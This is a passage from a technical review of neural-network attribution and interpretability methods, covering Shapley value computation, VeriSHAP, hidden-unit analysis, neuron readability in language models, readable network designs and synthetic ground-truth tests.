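Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar train a random forest to imitate the network, using the network's predicted classes as labels. They then explain the forest instead of the network, because the contributions of its inputs are easy to compute.

Each split in a decision tree tests one variable. Suppose 50% of the training cases at a node belong to the predicted class, and an income test sends the applicant to a child node where 70% do. Income then gets +0.2. If a test on debt next lowers the share to 60%, debt gets −0.1. The method adds up each variable's changes along the applicant's path through each tree and averages the totals over the forest.

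The forest may not behave like the network, so they check each explanation. They use the training cases to find typical contributions for each class, then assign a new case to the class whose typical contributions are closest. They trust the explanation if this class matches the network's prediction. They tested this on eight datasets, using networks with one hidden layer and 50 repetitions per dataset. When they used clusters to find the typical contributions, the share of trusted explanations ranged from 74% for artificial waveforms to 97% for breast cancer.

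This check is too weak to show that the contributions are faithful. On the German credit data, the forest predicted the same class as the network for about 81% of new applicants, but 90% of the explanations passed the check, so some must have passed even though the forest and the network disagreed. Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar also suggest that the check can pick out cases that the network classified correctly, but on this dataset 35 of the 36 explanations for wrong predictions passed, as did 145 of the 164 for correct ones. Even perfect agreement on classes wouldn't show that the contributions are faithful, as the table of four functions above demonstrates.

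### Exact values are hard to compute

There is almost certainly no shortcut that gives exact Shapley values for neural networks in general without going through all the subsets. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that computing them is #P-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). This class consists of counting problems, such as finding how many settings of a row of switches satisfy a list of conditions. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would also show that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

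The difficulty of computing Shapley values depends more on the model than on how absent inputs are defined. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues show that for decision trees and linear regression, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if absent inputs are set to a fixed reference or drawn independently, but computing them by conditioning on a finite dataset is NP-hard. For neural networks, they prove that the computation is hard even with a fixed reference, the simplest version.

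Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, looked for the source of the difficulty. They note that the problem is hard even for a single sigmoid unit with binary inputs. They then studied binarized networks, in which all weights and activations are −1 or +1, and found that width matters more than depth:

| What stays fixed | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Depth | Still hard, even with one hidden layer |
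| Width | Polynomial time, but the power may grow with the width |
| Width and sparsity | Efficient, even for very deep networks with many inputs |

Sparsity here means a threshold R, the number of inputs that must match a unit's weights for the unit to switch on. Their algorithm's main step takes time proportional to Rᵂ, where W is the width, multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. With R = 5, the first factor is about 10 million for a width of 10 and about 95 trillion for a width of 20, so the algorithm is efficient only for very narrow networks. Katakam's network has layers of 256 units and its weights aren't binary, so the result doesn't cover it.

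### VeriSHAP

Hardness results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. VeriSHAP, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It borrows techniques from network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within certain limits for a whole set of inputs. For one input i, it works as follows:

1. Put all subsets of the other inputs into a single group.
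2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the change in output that input i can cause for any subset in the group.
3. Multiply the bounds of each group by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula, and add up the results. The Shapley value must lie between the two sums.
4. Choose the groups that account for most of the gap between the sums. Split each in two, according to whether some other input is present or absent.
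5. Repeat from step 2 until the gap is small enough or disappears.

The algorithm saves work by not splitting a group whose two bounds are equal, however many subsets the group contains. In the worst case, it splits every group down to a single subset and so goes through all of them.

In the example network, the only input besides x₁ is x₂, which is 0 when absent and 1 when present. To bound the Shapley value of x₁, VeriSHAP also allows values of x₂ in between. Moving x₁ from 0 to 2 changes the output by 4 + x₂, so the Shapley value must be between 4 and 5. Splitting the group gives a change of exactly 4 without x₂ and 5 with it. Each half has a weight of ½, so the Shapley value is 4.5.

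Tracking only the range of each unit can make the bounds too wide. When x₁ = 2, h₁ and h₂ would both lie between 1 and 2, and the change would appear to be anywhere from 3 to 6. This ignores that h₂ falls as h₁ rises. By default, VeriSHAP uses linear bounds, which can take such relationships into account.

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on dense networks trained on tabular data, using independent drawing from 100 cases. The times are medians over ten test cases on one graphics processor. "Within 10%" means half the distance between the bounds is at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the algorithm ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute limit.

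| Dataset | Subsets | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 2¹⁶ | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 2²⁰ | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 2²² | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 2²³ | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 2²⁵ | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 2²⁷ | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 2³⁸ | 269 s | – | – |
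| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | 13 s | – | – |

The standard program that goes through every subset was faster on the first two datasets, at 4 and 9 seconds, but ran out of memory on all the others. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets, about 34 million, and bounds within 10% for up to 2⁶⁰.

It failed to reach even the 10% bounds on three more datasets: hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news, with 28, 56 and 58 inputs. The failures seem to depend on how complicated the network's function is between the case and the data. Size alone doesn't explain them, since the lung cancer network had two hidden layers of only 4 units, while the sonar network had 60 inputs and two layers of 32 units and took only 13 seconds. Users can tell early on whether a case will be slow, because the width of the first bounds predicts the amount of splitting well.

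The same explanation probably accounts for the running time on the mushroom data, which seems to contradict the hardness proofs. It grew only in proportion to the number of weights, up to a hidden layer of 32,768 units. Nearly all of these networks classified the mushrooms perfectly, so they had probably learned similar functions, and the extra units added little complexity. In another test, VeriSHAP took 34 seconds to find the exact Shapley values of 64 blocks of pixels for an image network's output. It could cover all 2⁶⁴ subsets of the blocks in that time because many of them gave the same output.

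Bounds within 10% of the output can be too loose to be useful when there are many inputs. If 60 inputs contributed equally to the sonar network's output, each would account for about 1.7% of it, and the bounds might not show whether a contribution was positive or negative. In a separate run on one sonar case, the bounds narrowed to 1.13% within 400 seconds, which would be barely enough.

KernelSHAP produces a single estimate much faster than VeriSHAP computes exact values, but you can't tell from one estimate how large its error is. Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times on each of three datasets, with as many samples as fit in memory. The 100 runs took 346 seconds for the mushrooms, 123 for credit default and 351 for the cars, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25, 133 and 316 seconds. They also used the exact values to measure the estimators' accuracy. A newer sampling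 method, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while another, TreeMSR, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Before VeriSHAP, researchers could make such comparisons only on networks with fewer inputs or on simpler models, such as decision trees.

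## Hidden units and networks designed to be readable

Even exact Shapley values leave out the steps by which a network reaches its output. Take the lender that approves anyone with a guarantor or a large deposit. Either of these networks would do:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

g = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If each input is 0 or 1, both networks output 0 for an applicant with neither a deposit nor a guarantor and 1 for everyone else. With (0, 0) as the reference, Shapley values depend only on these outputs, so they are the same for both networks. But the hidden unit in f is active only for applicants with neither, while the second unit in g is active only for those with a deposit and no guarantor. This difference affects the outputs once the inputs can take other values. For someone with half the deposit and a guarantee for half the loan, f outputs 1 and g outputs 0.5.

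### Contributions of hidden units

We can also compute contributions for hidden units. In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution is its outgoing weight times the change in its output from the reference. In the example network at (2, 1), this gives 4 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. Units in earlier layers affect the output through further activation functions, so we have to treat them as the inputs of the remaining network and apply a method such as Integrated Gradients. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) also consider ActGrad, a simpler method that applies gradient times input to hidden units, but they found it prone to noise.

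Integrated Gradients can also split each input's contribution according to the hidden unit it passes through:

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8/3 | 2 | 14/3 |
| x₂ | 4/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The row totals are the input contributions and the column totals are the hidden-unit contributions. In Katakam's network, such a table for one output and one case would have 5,120 entries for the first hidden layer alone. A reader would also need to know what each of the 256 units responds to.

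### Linear Lens

Danish, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Lens*, describe each first-layer unit by the inputs that drive it. They multiply each input by its weight into the unit, average the absolute values over the data, and divide by the total for all inputs. The result is a set of shares πⱼ that add up to 1, much like the shares in Garson's algorithm but adjusted for the typical size of each input. They then calculate the entropy of the shares:

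e = −Σⱼ πⱼ · log πⱼ

Entropy is low if one input dominates and highest if all inputs have equal shares. Finally, the method compares each unit's entropy with its layer's average. A unit whose entropy is more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average counts as monosemantic, meaning it responds mainly to one input. A unit whose entropy is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average counts as "dead", and units in between count as polysemantic. For deeper layers, the method repeats the calculation with the previous layer's outputs in place of the inputs.

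A "dead" unit here is one for which no input stands out, and Danish and colleagues acknowledge that such a unit can still influence the output. The label is confusing because "dead" usually refers to a unit that never activates.

Danish and colleagues tested Linear Lens on hourly electricity use in ten places: two student residences, four houses, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office. The networks predicted the next 24 hours from the previous 24. Some were dense, while others were LSTMs, which process sequences step by step, or transformers, the design behind most language models. They conclude that over 90% of first-layer units respond to several inputs and over 90% of deeper units combine several signals. In their detailed results, however, the range is 86% to 98% for the first layer and only 50% to 88% for the deeper ones.

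The cut-offs mostly determine the first-layer figure. If the entropies in a layer are normally distributed, 5% of the units fall below the lower cut-off and 5% above the upper one, whatever the network has learned. Because the cut-offs are relative, they can also produce strange labels. One unit in the office transformer counts as monosemantic even though it took 35% of its input from the hour and 20% from each of three other variables.

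Danish and colleagues also built a test with known answers, using four units designed to respond to one, one, two and all eight inputs. They report that Linear Lens classified all four correctly. But the units' entropies were −0.88, −0.78, 0.05 and 1.62 standard deviations from the average, so none passed a cut-off and all four should have counted as polysemantic. The entropies still put the units in the right order, which suggests that the shares are useful and the cut-offs are the problem.

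In a study with 400 participants, people rated explanations of single units, whole layers and whole networks on a five-point scale. Danish and colleagues report that trust, clarity and usefulness improved from units to layers and from layers to networks. The medians also improve (for comprehensibility, from 3.91 to 4.18 to 4.40), but the average comprehensibility rating falls from 4.88 to 4.15 to 3.37. The last average is inconsistent with the reported median and minimum. If half the ratings are at least 4.40 and none is below 3.12, the average must be at least 3.76, so some of the published statistics are wrong. Even correct ratings would show only that people found the explanations clear, since the questionnaire didn't test whether they could predict a forecast.

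### CODEC

Melander and colleagues look for groups of hidden units that contribute together. They developed their method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), on image networks, mainly ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose units form channels. Each channel applies the same weights at every position in the image. For 50,000 photos in 1,000 classes, they used Integrated Gradients to calculate each channel's contribution to the score of the network's top class.

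They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each photo's list of contributions by adding up a few patterns from a stock. Each pattern is a set of weighted channels, and there were three times as many patterns as channels. On average, the rebuilt contributions accounted for 85% of the variation in the originals. The patterns cover only positive contributions, so they leave out channels that work by ruling a class out.

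The contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations (the units' outputs) were, and the concentration increased with depth. A highly active channel can lower the top class's score or have no effect on it, which activations alone don't show. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones at other positions in the image. This tendency weakened in deeper layers.

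The patterns also matched image classes better than patterns computed from activations, especially in the middle layers, even though the autoencoder never saw the class labels. Some patterns corresponded to parts of objects. One pattern closely related to violins picked out shiny wood and hands, including in photos of other things.

Pictures like these are weak evidence alone. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that feature attribution and sparse autoencoders can both produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Switching channels off provides better evidence for CODEC. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two patterns most related to black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on other classes. Across all 1,000 classes, patterns of contributions identified the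 necessary channels more reliably than patterns of activations. The same test was less successful on a vision transformer.

### Neurons in language models

Transformers also contain dense layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between words. Researchers call the hidden units of these dense layers neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text. Similarly, h₁ in the example network adds 2 times its activation to the output.

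For several years, most researchers thought these neurons were unreadable. Many appeared polysemantic, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as activating on multiple unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which replace the neurons with learned patterns.

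In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warned that these percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

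In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give a reason to ignore weak activations. They studied a model that sends each word through a few of its many dense subnetworks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

That result doesn't carry over to every model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment grew about twentyfold. A full explanation of a single prediction therefore involves more neurons in the larger models.

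In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap classify neurons by what they contribute as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributes the name "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the contributions with the J-lens, a technique that uses average slopes to translate a model's internal state into words, so the figure depends partly on the quality of that translation.

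They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. Readable neurons are therefore not enough to make a model readable. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and a list of what each one does wouldn't explain how they combine.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete explanation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on breaking models into components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching unwanted behavior that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

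Linear Lens and the language-model studies use "polysemantic" differently, which may be why their conclusions seem opposite. A unit that responds to hot weekday afternoons, in a neural network trained on electricity data, depends on the temperature, the hour and the day of the week. Linear Lens would probably call it polysemantic, while Cammarata would probably say it has a single function. Linear Lens would also put about 90% of a language model's neurons in its middle category if their entropies were normally distributed.

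There may also be a real difference between the networks. Every electricity forecast depends on the hour and usually on the temperature, so a small network gains little by reserving a unit for one of them. A language model is trained on a vast number of subjects, few of which come up in any one sentence, and it has enough neurons for many to specialize. So we can't assume that a lending network's units are as readable as Cammarata's neurons, particularly if the network is as small as those in the Re3 tests, which had at most 28 hidden units.

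### One subnetwork per input

Instead of explaining a dense network after training, we can choose a design that is easier to read. An additive network gives each input its own subnetwork and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

The contribution of input i is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the value of gᵢ at the reference. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give this answer, because there are no interactions between inputs to divide among them. A plot of each gᵢ shows how its input affects the output in every case, so 20 curves would completely describe a network with 20 inputs.

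An additive network can't represent interactions between inputs. In the example network, the four combinations of input values from the case and the reference give outputs of 0, 4, 0 and 5. The closest additive fit gives −0.25, 4.25, 0.25 and 4.75, so every output is wrong by 0.25. Its contributions at (2, 1) are 4.5 and 0.5, the same as the original network's Shapley values. The error is small here, but if a lender approved applicants who had exactly one of two items, the best additive fit would give every applicant 0.5.

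This matters more on some real datasets than on others. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) compared additive networks with ordinary deep networks. For predicting deaths in intensive care, both scored about 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For California house prices, the additive network's typical error was about 0.56, roughly 14% higher than the ordinary network's 0.49. Location probably explains part of the gap, since longitude and latitude mean little separately. Subnetworks for selected pairs of inputs can recover some of the lost accuracy, but each pair's contribution is a surface instead of a curve.

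### Networks that output their own weights

Another design keeps interactions by letting a dense network choose the coefficients of a linear model for each case:

f(x) = b + w₁(x)·x₁ + … + wₙ(x)·xₙ

Richman and Wüthrich (2021) use this form in *LocalGLMnet*. The dense network outputs the weights wᵢ(x), and the contributions wᵢ(x)·xᵢ always add up to the output minus b. In principle this loses no accuracy, because the formula can match any output with suitable weights, except when all the inputs are zero.

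This flexibility is also the main weakness. Ordinary training rewards a correct sum regardless of how it is divided among the inputs, so the network's own contributions can be as arbitrary as any we might invent afterward. For example, with b = 0, an output of 5 at (2, 1) requires only that 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Weights of (2, 1) give contributions of 4 and 1, while weights of (50, −95) give 100 and −95.

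Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, add a penalty that keeps the weights close to the function's slopes. This rules out extreme weights but can conflict with accuracy. The example network has slopes of (3, 1) and a constant of −2 at (2, 1), but slopes of (1, −1) and a constant of 0 at (0.5, 0.2). With one fixed b, weights equal to the slopes can't give the right outputs at both points. The dense network that produces the weights is also still as hard to read as any other.

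### Training with few connections

A third option is to remove most of the weights. Each route from an input to an output of Katakam's network uses five weights. If we deleted nine in ten weights at random, only one route in 100,000 would survive, and the average number of routes between an input and an output would fall from 536,870,912 to about 5,400. If we deleted 99 in 100, the average would be 0.05, so most inputs would have no route to most outputs. Random deletion would ruin the network, so training has to determine which connections to keep.

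Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the matching quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies the result to the end of the text.

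Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction error. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match a dense model's abilities. That much extra computation would be impractical for a leading language model, though perhaps not for a network as small as Katakam's.

Removing connections can make interactions easier to trace, though it doesn't remove them. In the example network, which has six weights, we can calculate the interaction separately for each hidden unit. At (2, 1), with zeros as the reference, the interaction through h₁ is 2, because x₂ affects the output through that unit only once x₁ has lifted it past its bias. The interaction through h₂ is −1, because x₂ can reduce that unit's output only when x₁ has made it active. These sum to 1, the amount of output that the attribution methods divide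 differently.

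## Tests on synthetic data with known answers

With synthetic data, researchers choose the rule that turns inputs into labels, so they can calculate what each input contributes to the rule and score an attribution method against the result. They can't check a lending network's attributions this way, because nobody fully knows why people repay loans. But as with Olden's simulation, a poor score may mean that the network learned something other than the rule.

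### AGOP-IxG and four standard methods

Katakam ran a test of this kind to evaluate AGOP-IxG, which adjusts a case's gradient before multiplying it by the input. The method first computes the gradient g of the predicted class's score for each of the n training cases, then averages the products of their slopes:

M = (1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The matrix M is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its entry for inputs j and k is the average product of their slopes. The method splits M into perpendicular directions, drops any less than 1% as strong as the strongest, and multiplies the case's gradient by what is left. It then multiplies each adjusted slope by the input's distance from its training average, takes absolute values, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

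The filter is meant to remove slopes that are peculiar to one case, but it can also remove real effects. Suppose half the training cases for the example network lie where the slopes are (3, 1) and half where they are (1, −1). M then has the rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and both of its directions are strong enough to keep. At (0.5, 0.2), the filter turns the slopes (1, −1) into (4, 0), so x₂ gets a contribution of zero, even though setting x₂ to zero there would raise the output from 0.3 to 0.5.

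The test used three tasks, each with 20 inputs, three classes and 5,000 cases, of which 4,000 were for training. Each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding random noise. The scores follow these rules, and all other inputs are pure noise:

| Task | Scores of the three classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | Three weighted sums of x₁ to x₅ |
| Sparse | sin(x₁) + x₂²; x₃x₄ + x₅; cos(x₁ + x₂) + x₄² |
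| Interaction | x₁x₂ + x₃; x₄x₅ + x₆; x₁x₄ + x₂x₅ |

For each task, Katakam trained the dense network with hidden layers of 256, 256, 128 and 64 units and compared five methods on the test cases that the network classified correctly. The rank correlation measures how closely a method's ranking of the inputs matches the true ranking, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random ranking. The next column gives the share of the truly most important inputs (five, or six in the interaction task) that the method also ranks in its top five or six. The last column gives the share of the attribution that goes to noise inputs, so lower is better. All figures are averages over four repetitions, each with new data and a new network.

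| Task | Method | Rank correlation | Top inputs found | Share on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | **0.707** | 0.895 | **0.066** |
| | LIME | 0.696 | **0.915** | 0.172 |
| | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| | Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| Sparse | AGOP-IxG | **0.516** | 0.514 | **0.244** |
| | SHAP | 0.511 | **0.515** | 0.409 |
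| | Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| | Gradient times input | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
| | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | **0.534** | **0.521** | **0.402** |
| | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| | Gradient times input | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

In every task, AGOP-IxG had the best rank correlation and assigned the smallest share of the total contribution to noise inputs. It took less than 0.1 seconds for a whole test set, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP. Every method did worse on the nonlinear tasks, and LIME fell the most, from second place to last. In the interaction task, LIME assigned 63% of the total contribution to noise inputs, close to the 70% that equal contributions for all 20 inputs would give.

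Part of the fall in rank correlation probably comes from how the methods are scored. In the linear task, 15 inputs have a true contribution of zero and tie for last place. A method that gives them even slightly different contributions can't score above 0.76, so AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to the limit. In the nonlinear tasks, each class's score depends on only two to four inputs. If the true contributions come from that score alone, as Katakam's formula for the linear task implies, the limit drops to between 0.52 and 0.70, depending on the class. This could explain much of AGOP-IxG's fall, but not LIME's.

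The definition of the true contributions also favors some methods. In the nonlinear tasks, they are defined as the absolute values of gradient times input, calculated on the rule. For the score x₁x₂ + x₃ at x₁ = x₂ = 1.2 and x₃ = 1, this gives 1.44, 1.44 and 1. Shapley values with zeros as the reference would split the product equally and give 0.72, 0.72 and 1. Even if computed perfectly, they would rank x₃ first, while the defined contributions rank it last.

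A more basic difficulty is that the networks fitted their training data perfectly but classified only 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0% of new cases correctly in the three tasks. Katakam attributes the errors to random noise in the labels. But a network that reproduces every training label has also memorized the ones that the noise changed, and it probably used the 14 or 15 noise inputs to tell those cases apart. The networks gave their wrong answers an average probability of about 94%. Some of the weight that SHAP or Integrated Gradients puts on noise inputs may therefore reflect how the network works, and AGOP-IxG's low share on noise may mean that it misses part of this.

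Katakam also compared the methods on two real datasets using ROAR (remove and retrain). This test replaces the inputs that a method ranks highest with their averages, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. Accuracy is plotted as the share of replaced inputs rises from 0 to 50%, and a smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. On census data for predicting income, the areas ranged from 0.3940 for Integrated Gradients to 0.4005 for AGOP-IxG. On credit card defaults, they ranged from 0.3743 for LIME to 0.3834 for gradient times input, with AGOP-IxG third.

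The areas for all five methods were thus within 0.01 of each other on both datasets. Katakam concludes that the methods identify comparably important inputs. The areas might also be close because the test hardly distinguished good rankings from bad ones. Dividing them by 0.5 gives average accuracies of 79% to 80% for income and 75% to 77% for defaults, only slightly below the original 81.5% and 77.4%. A common criticism of such tests is that retrained networks can switch to correlated inputs. On the income data, removing the top 5% to 10% of inputs slightly raised the accuracy for four of the five methods.

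### Earlier tests with additive rules

A network is more likely to learn the rule from a larger training set. In *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The correlations between the points matched those in real observations. The rule was a sum of 458 functions, one per point, each made of six straight segments and equal to zero at the average temperature. With the average as the reference, the true contribution of a point is the value of its function.

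They trained a dense network with six hidden layers, of 512 down to 16 units, on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output, while a linear model explained 65%. They then measured the correlation between each map of contributions and the true one:

| Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | about 0 |
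| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 |
| LRP, basic rule | about 0.8 |

The near-zero correlations confirm on a large scale that sensitivities and contributions are different quantities. A variant of LRP that follows only positive influences gave every point the same sign as the prediction, so it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output in a case where the Atlantic lowered it.

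The best methods reached only 0.8. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients would have scored 1 if the network had learned the rule exactly, since both are exact for a sum of separate functions. The shortfall must therefore come from the variation that the network missed, which was less than 1%, and from differences between the network and the rule that hardly affect the predictions. Neighboring points have similar temperatures, so the network can shift weight from one to another with little loss of accuracy. Evidently, a network can predict almost perfectly and still divide the output among its inputs quite differently from the rule that generated the data.

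Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, studied why methods disagree when the inputs are independent. They generated each outcome by adding up the separate effects of 12 inputs, plus noise. They trained dense networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and repeated each setting 200 times. For each input, they measured the correlation between its contributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases.

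The three settings had linear effects, piecewise linear effects and effects with sudden jumps. The networks explained about 92%, 75% and 57% to 60% of the variation, respectively, compared with 92%, 47% and 23% for a linear model. The networks had therefore learned much, but not all, of the nonlinearity.

Plain gradients did badly again, because the slope of a linear effect is the same for every case and so can't show how the effect varies between cases. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but was less accurate and less stable on the others. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with the average as the reference, had consistently high correlations, as did methods that approximate Shapley values. Methods with zeros as the reference did worse when the inputs weren't centered on zero, and using the average instead largely fixed this.

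Koenen and Wright conclude that different reference inputs are the main cause of disagreement between methods. They compare methods by correlation, which stays the same when a constant is added to every contribution, and changing the reference often adds such a constant. For example, if an input has a slope of 1 and an average of 2, its contribution at a value of 2 is 2 when the reference is zero and 0 when the reference is the average. Over many cases, the two sets of contributions have a correlation of 1, but they can rank the inputs of a single case very differently.

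The design of the simulation makes this conclusion more likely, because without interactions, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values must agree if they share a reference. The example network does have an interaction, and there the complete methods disagree slightly even with the same reference, giving x₁ a contribution between 4.17 and 4.67. Changing the reference moved that contribution between 0 and 5. So the conclusion may well hold more widely, but the simulation can't establish that.

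In another simulation, the methods that had done worst were among the best. Koenen and Wright used 20 inputs, ten of which had no effect, and checked whether the ten largest contributions in each case belonged to the ten relevant inputs. Plain gradients separated relevant from irrelevant inputs almost perfectly when the effects were linear. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with a single reference, made more mistakes, probably because relevant inputs near their reference values get contributions near zero. The most reliable method overall was a version of DeepSHAP that uses the RevealCancel rule and averages over many references.

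### Inputs that only cancel noise

In all these tests, an input without a true effect was irrelevant, and a network that learned the rule perfectly would ignore it. This isn't always so. Suppose y is the target, e is noise unrelated to it, and the network receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + e

x₂ = e

The second input, x₂, has no statistical relation to y by itself. But x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so the best possible network has to use both inputs. An input like x₂, which is statistically unrelated to the target but helps a model cancel noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

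A dense network can compute x₁ − x₂ with two hidden units, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If y = 2 and e = 5, the inputs are 7 and 5 and the output is 2. With zeros as the reference, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give contributions of 7 and −5. The contribution of x₂, which is unrelated to the target, is more than twice the output in magnitude.

Conditioning reduces the suppressor's contribution but doesn't remove it. If y and e are normally distributed with means of zero and equal variances, the expected output is 3.5 when only x₁ = 7 is present, and 0 when only x₂ = 5 is present. The Shapley values are then 2.75 for x₁ and −0.75 for x₂.

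One method that does give x₂ zero is to measure how much each input varies together with the network's output across the data, which is their covariance. In the example, the covariance for x₁ equals the variance of y. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on 100 datasets of small images. Some pixels carried the signal, while others carried only noise that overlapped with it. When the signal was strong, covariance separated the signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LIME scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, all the classifiers were linear, and each input's covariance describes the whole dataset instead of a single case.

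### XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear tasks. A network has to classify images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The correct explanation is the set of pixels that the shapes cover. In some datasets, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In others, it is smoothed, so neighboring pixels have similar noise. Pixels next to a shape then act as suppressors, because they help the network estimate the noise behind the shape.

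Each dataset has 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes in each task so that the networks averaged at least 80% accuracy. These are the settings and results for their dense network, which has four layers:

| Task | Shape strength, independent noise | Accuracy | Shape strength, smoothed noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape, fixed place, added to the noise | 0.03 | 87.9% | 0.02 | 100.0% |
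| One shape, fixed place, multiplied with the noise | 0.64 | 85.8% | 0.04 | 89.2% |
| One shape, moved and rotated | 0.575 | 88.9% | 0.375 | 99.5% |
| Both shapes, with equal or opposite signs | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

The network was more accurate with smoothed noise even where the shapes were fainter. We would expect this if the network used the surrounding pixels to cancel the noise.

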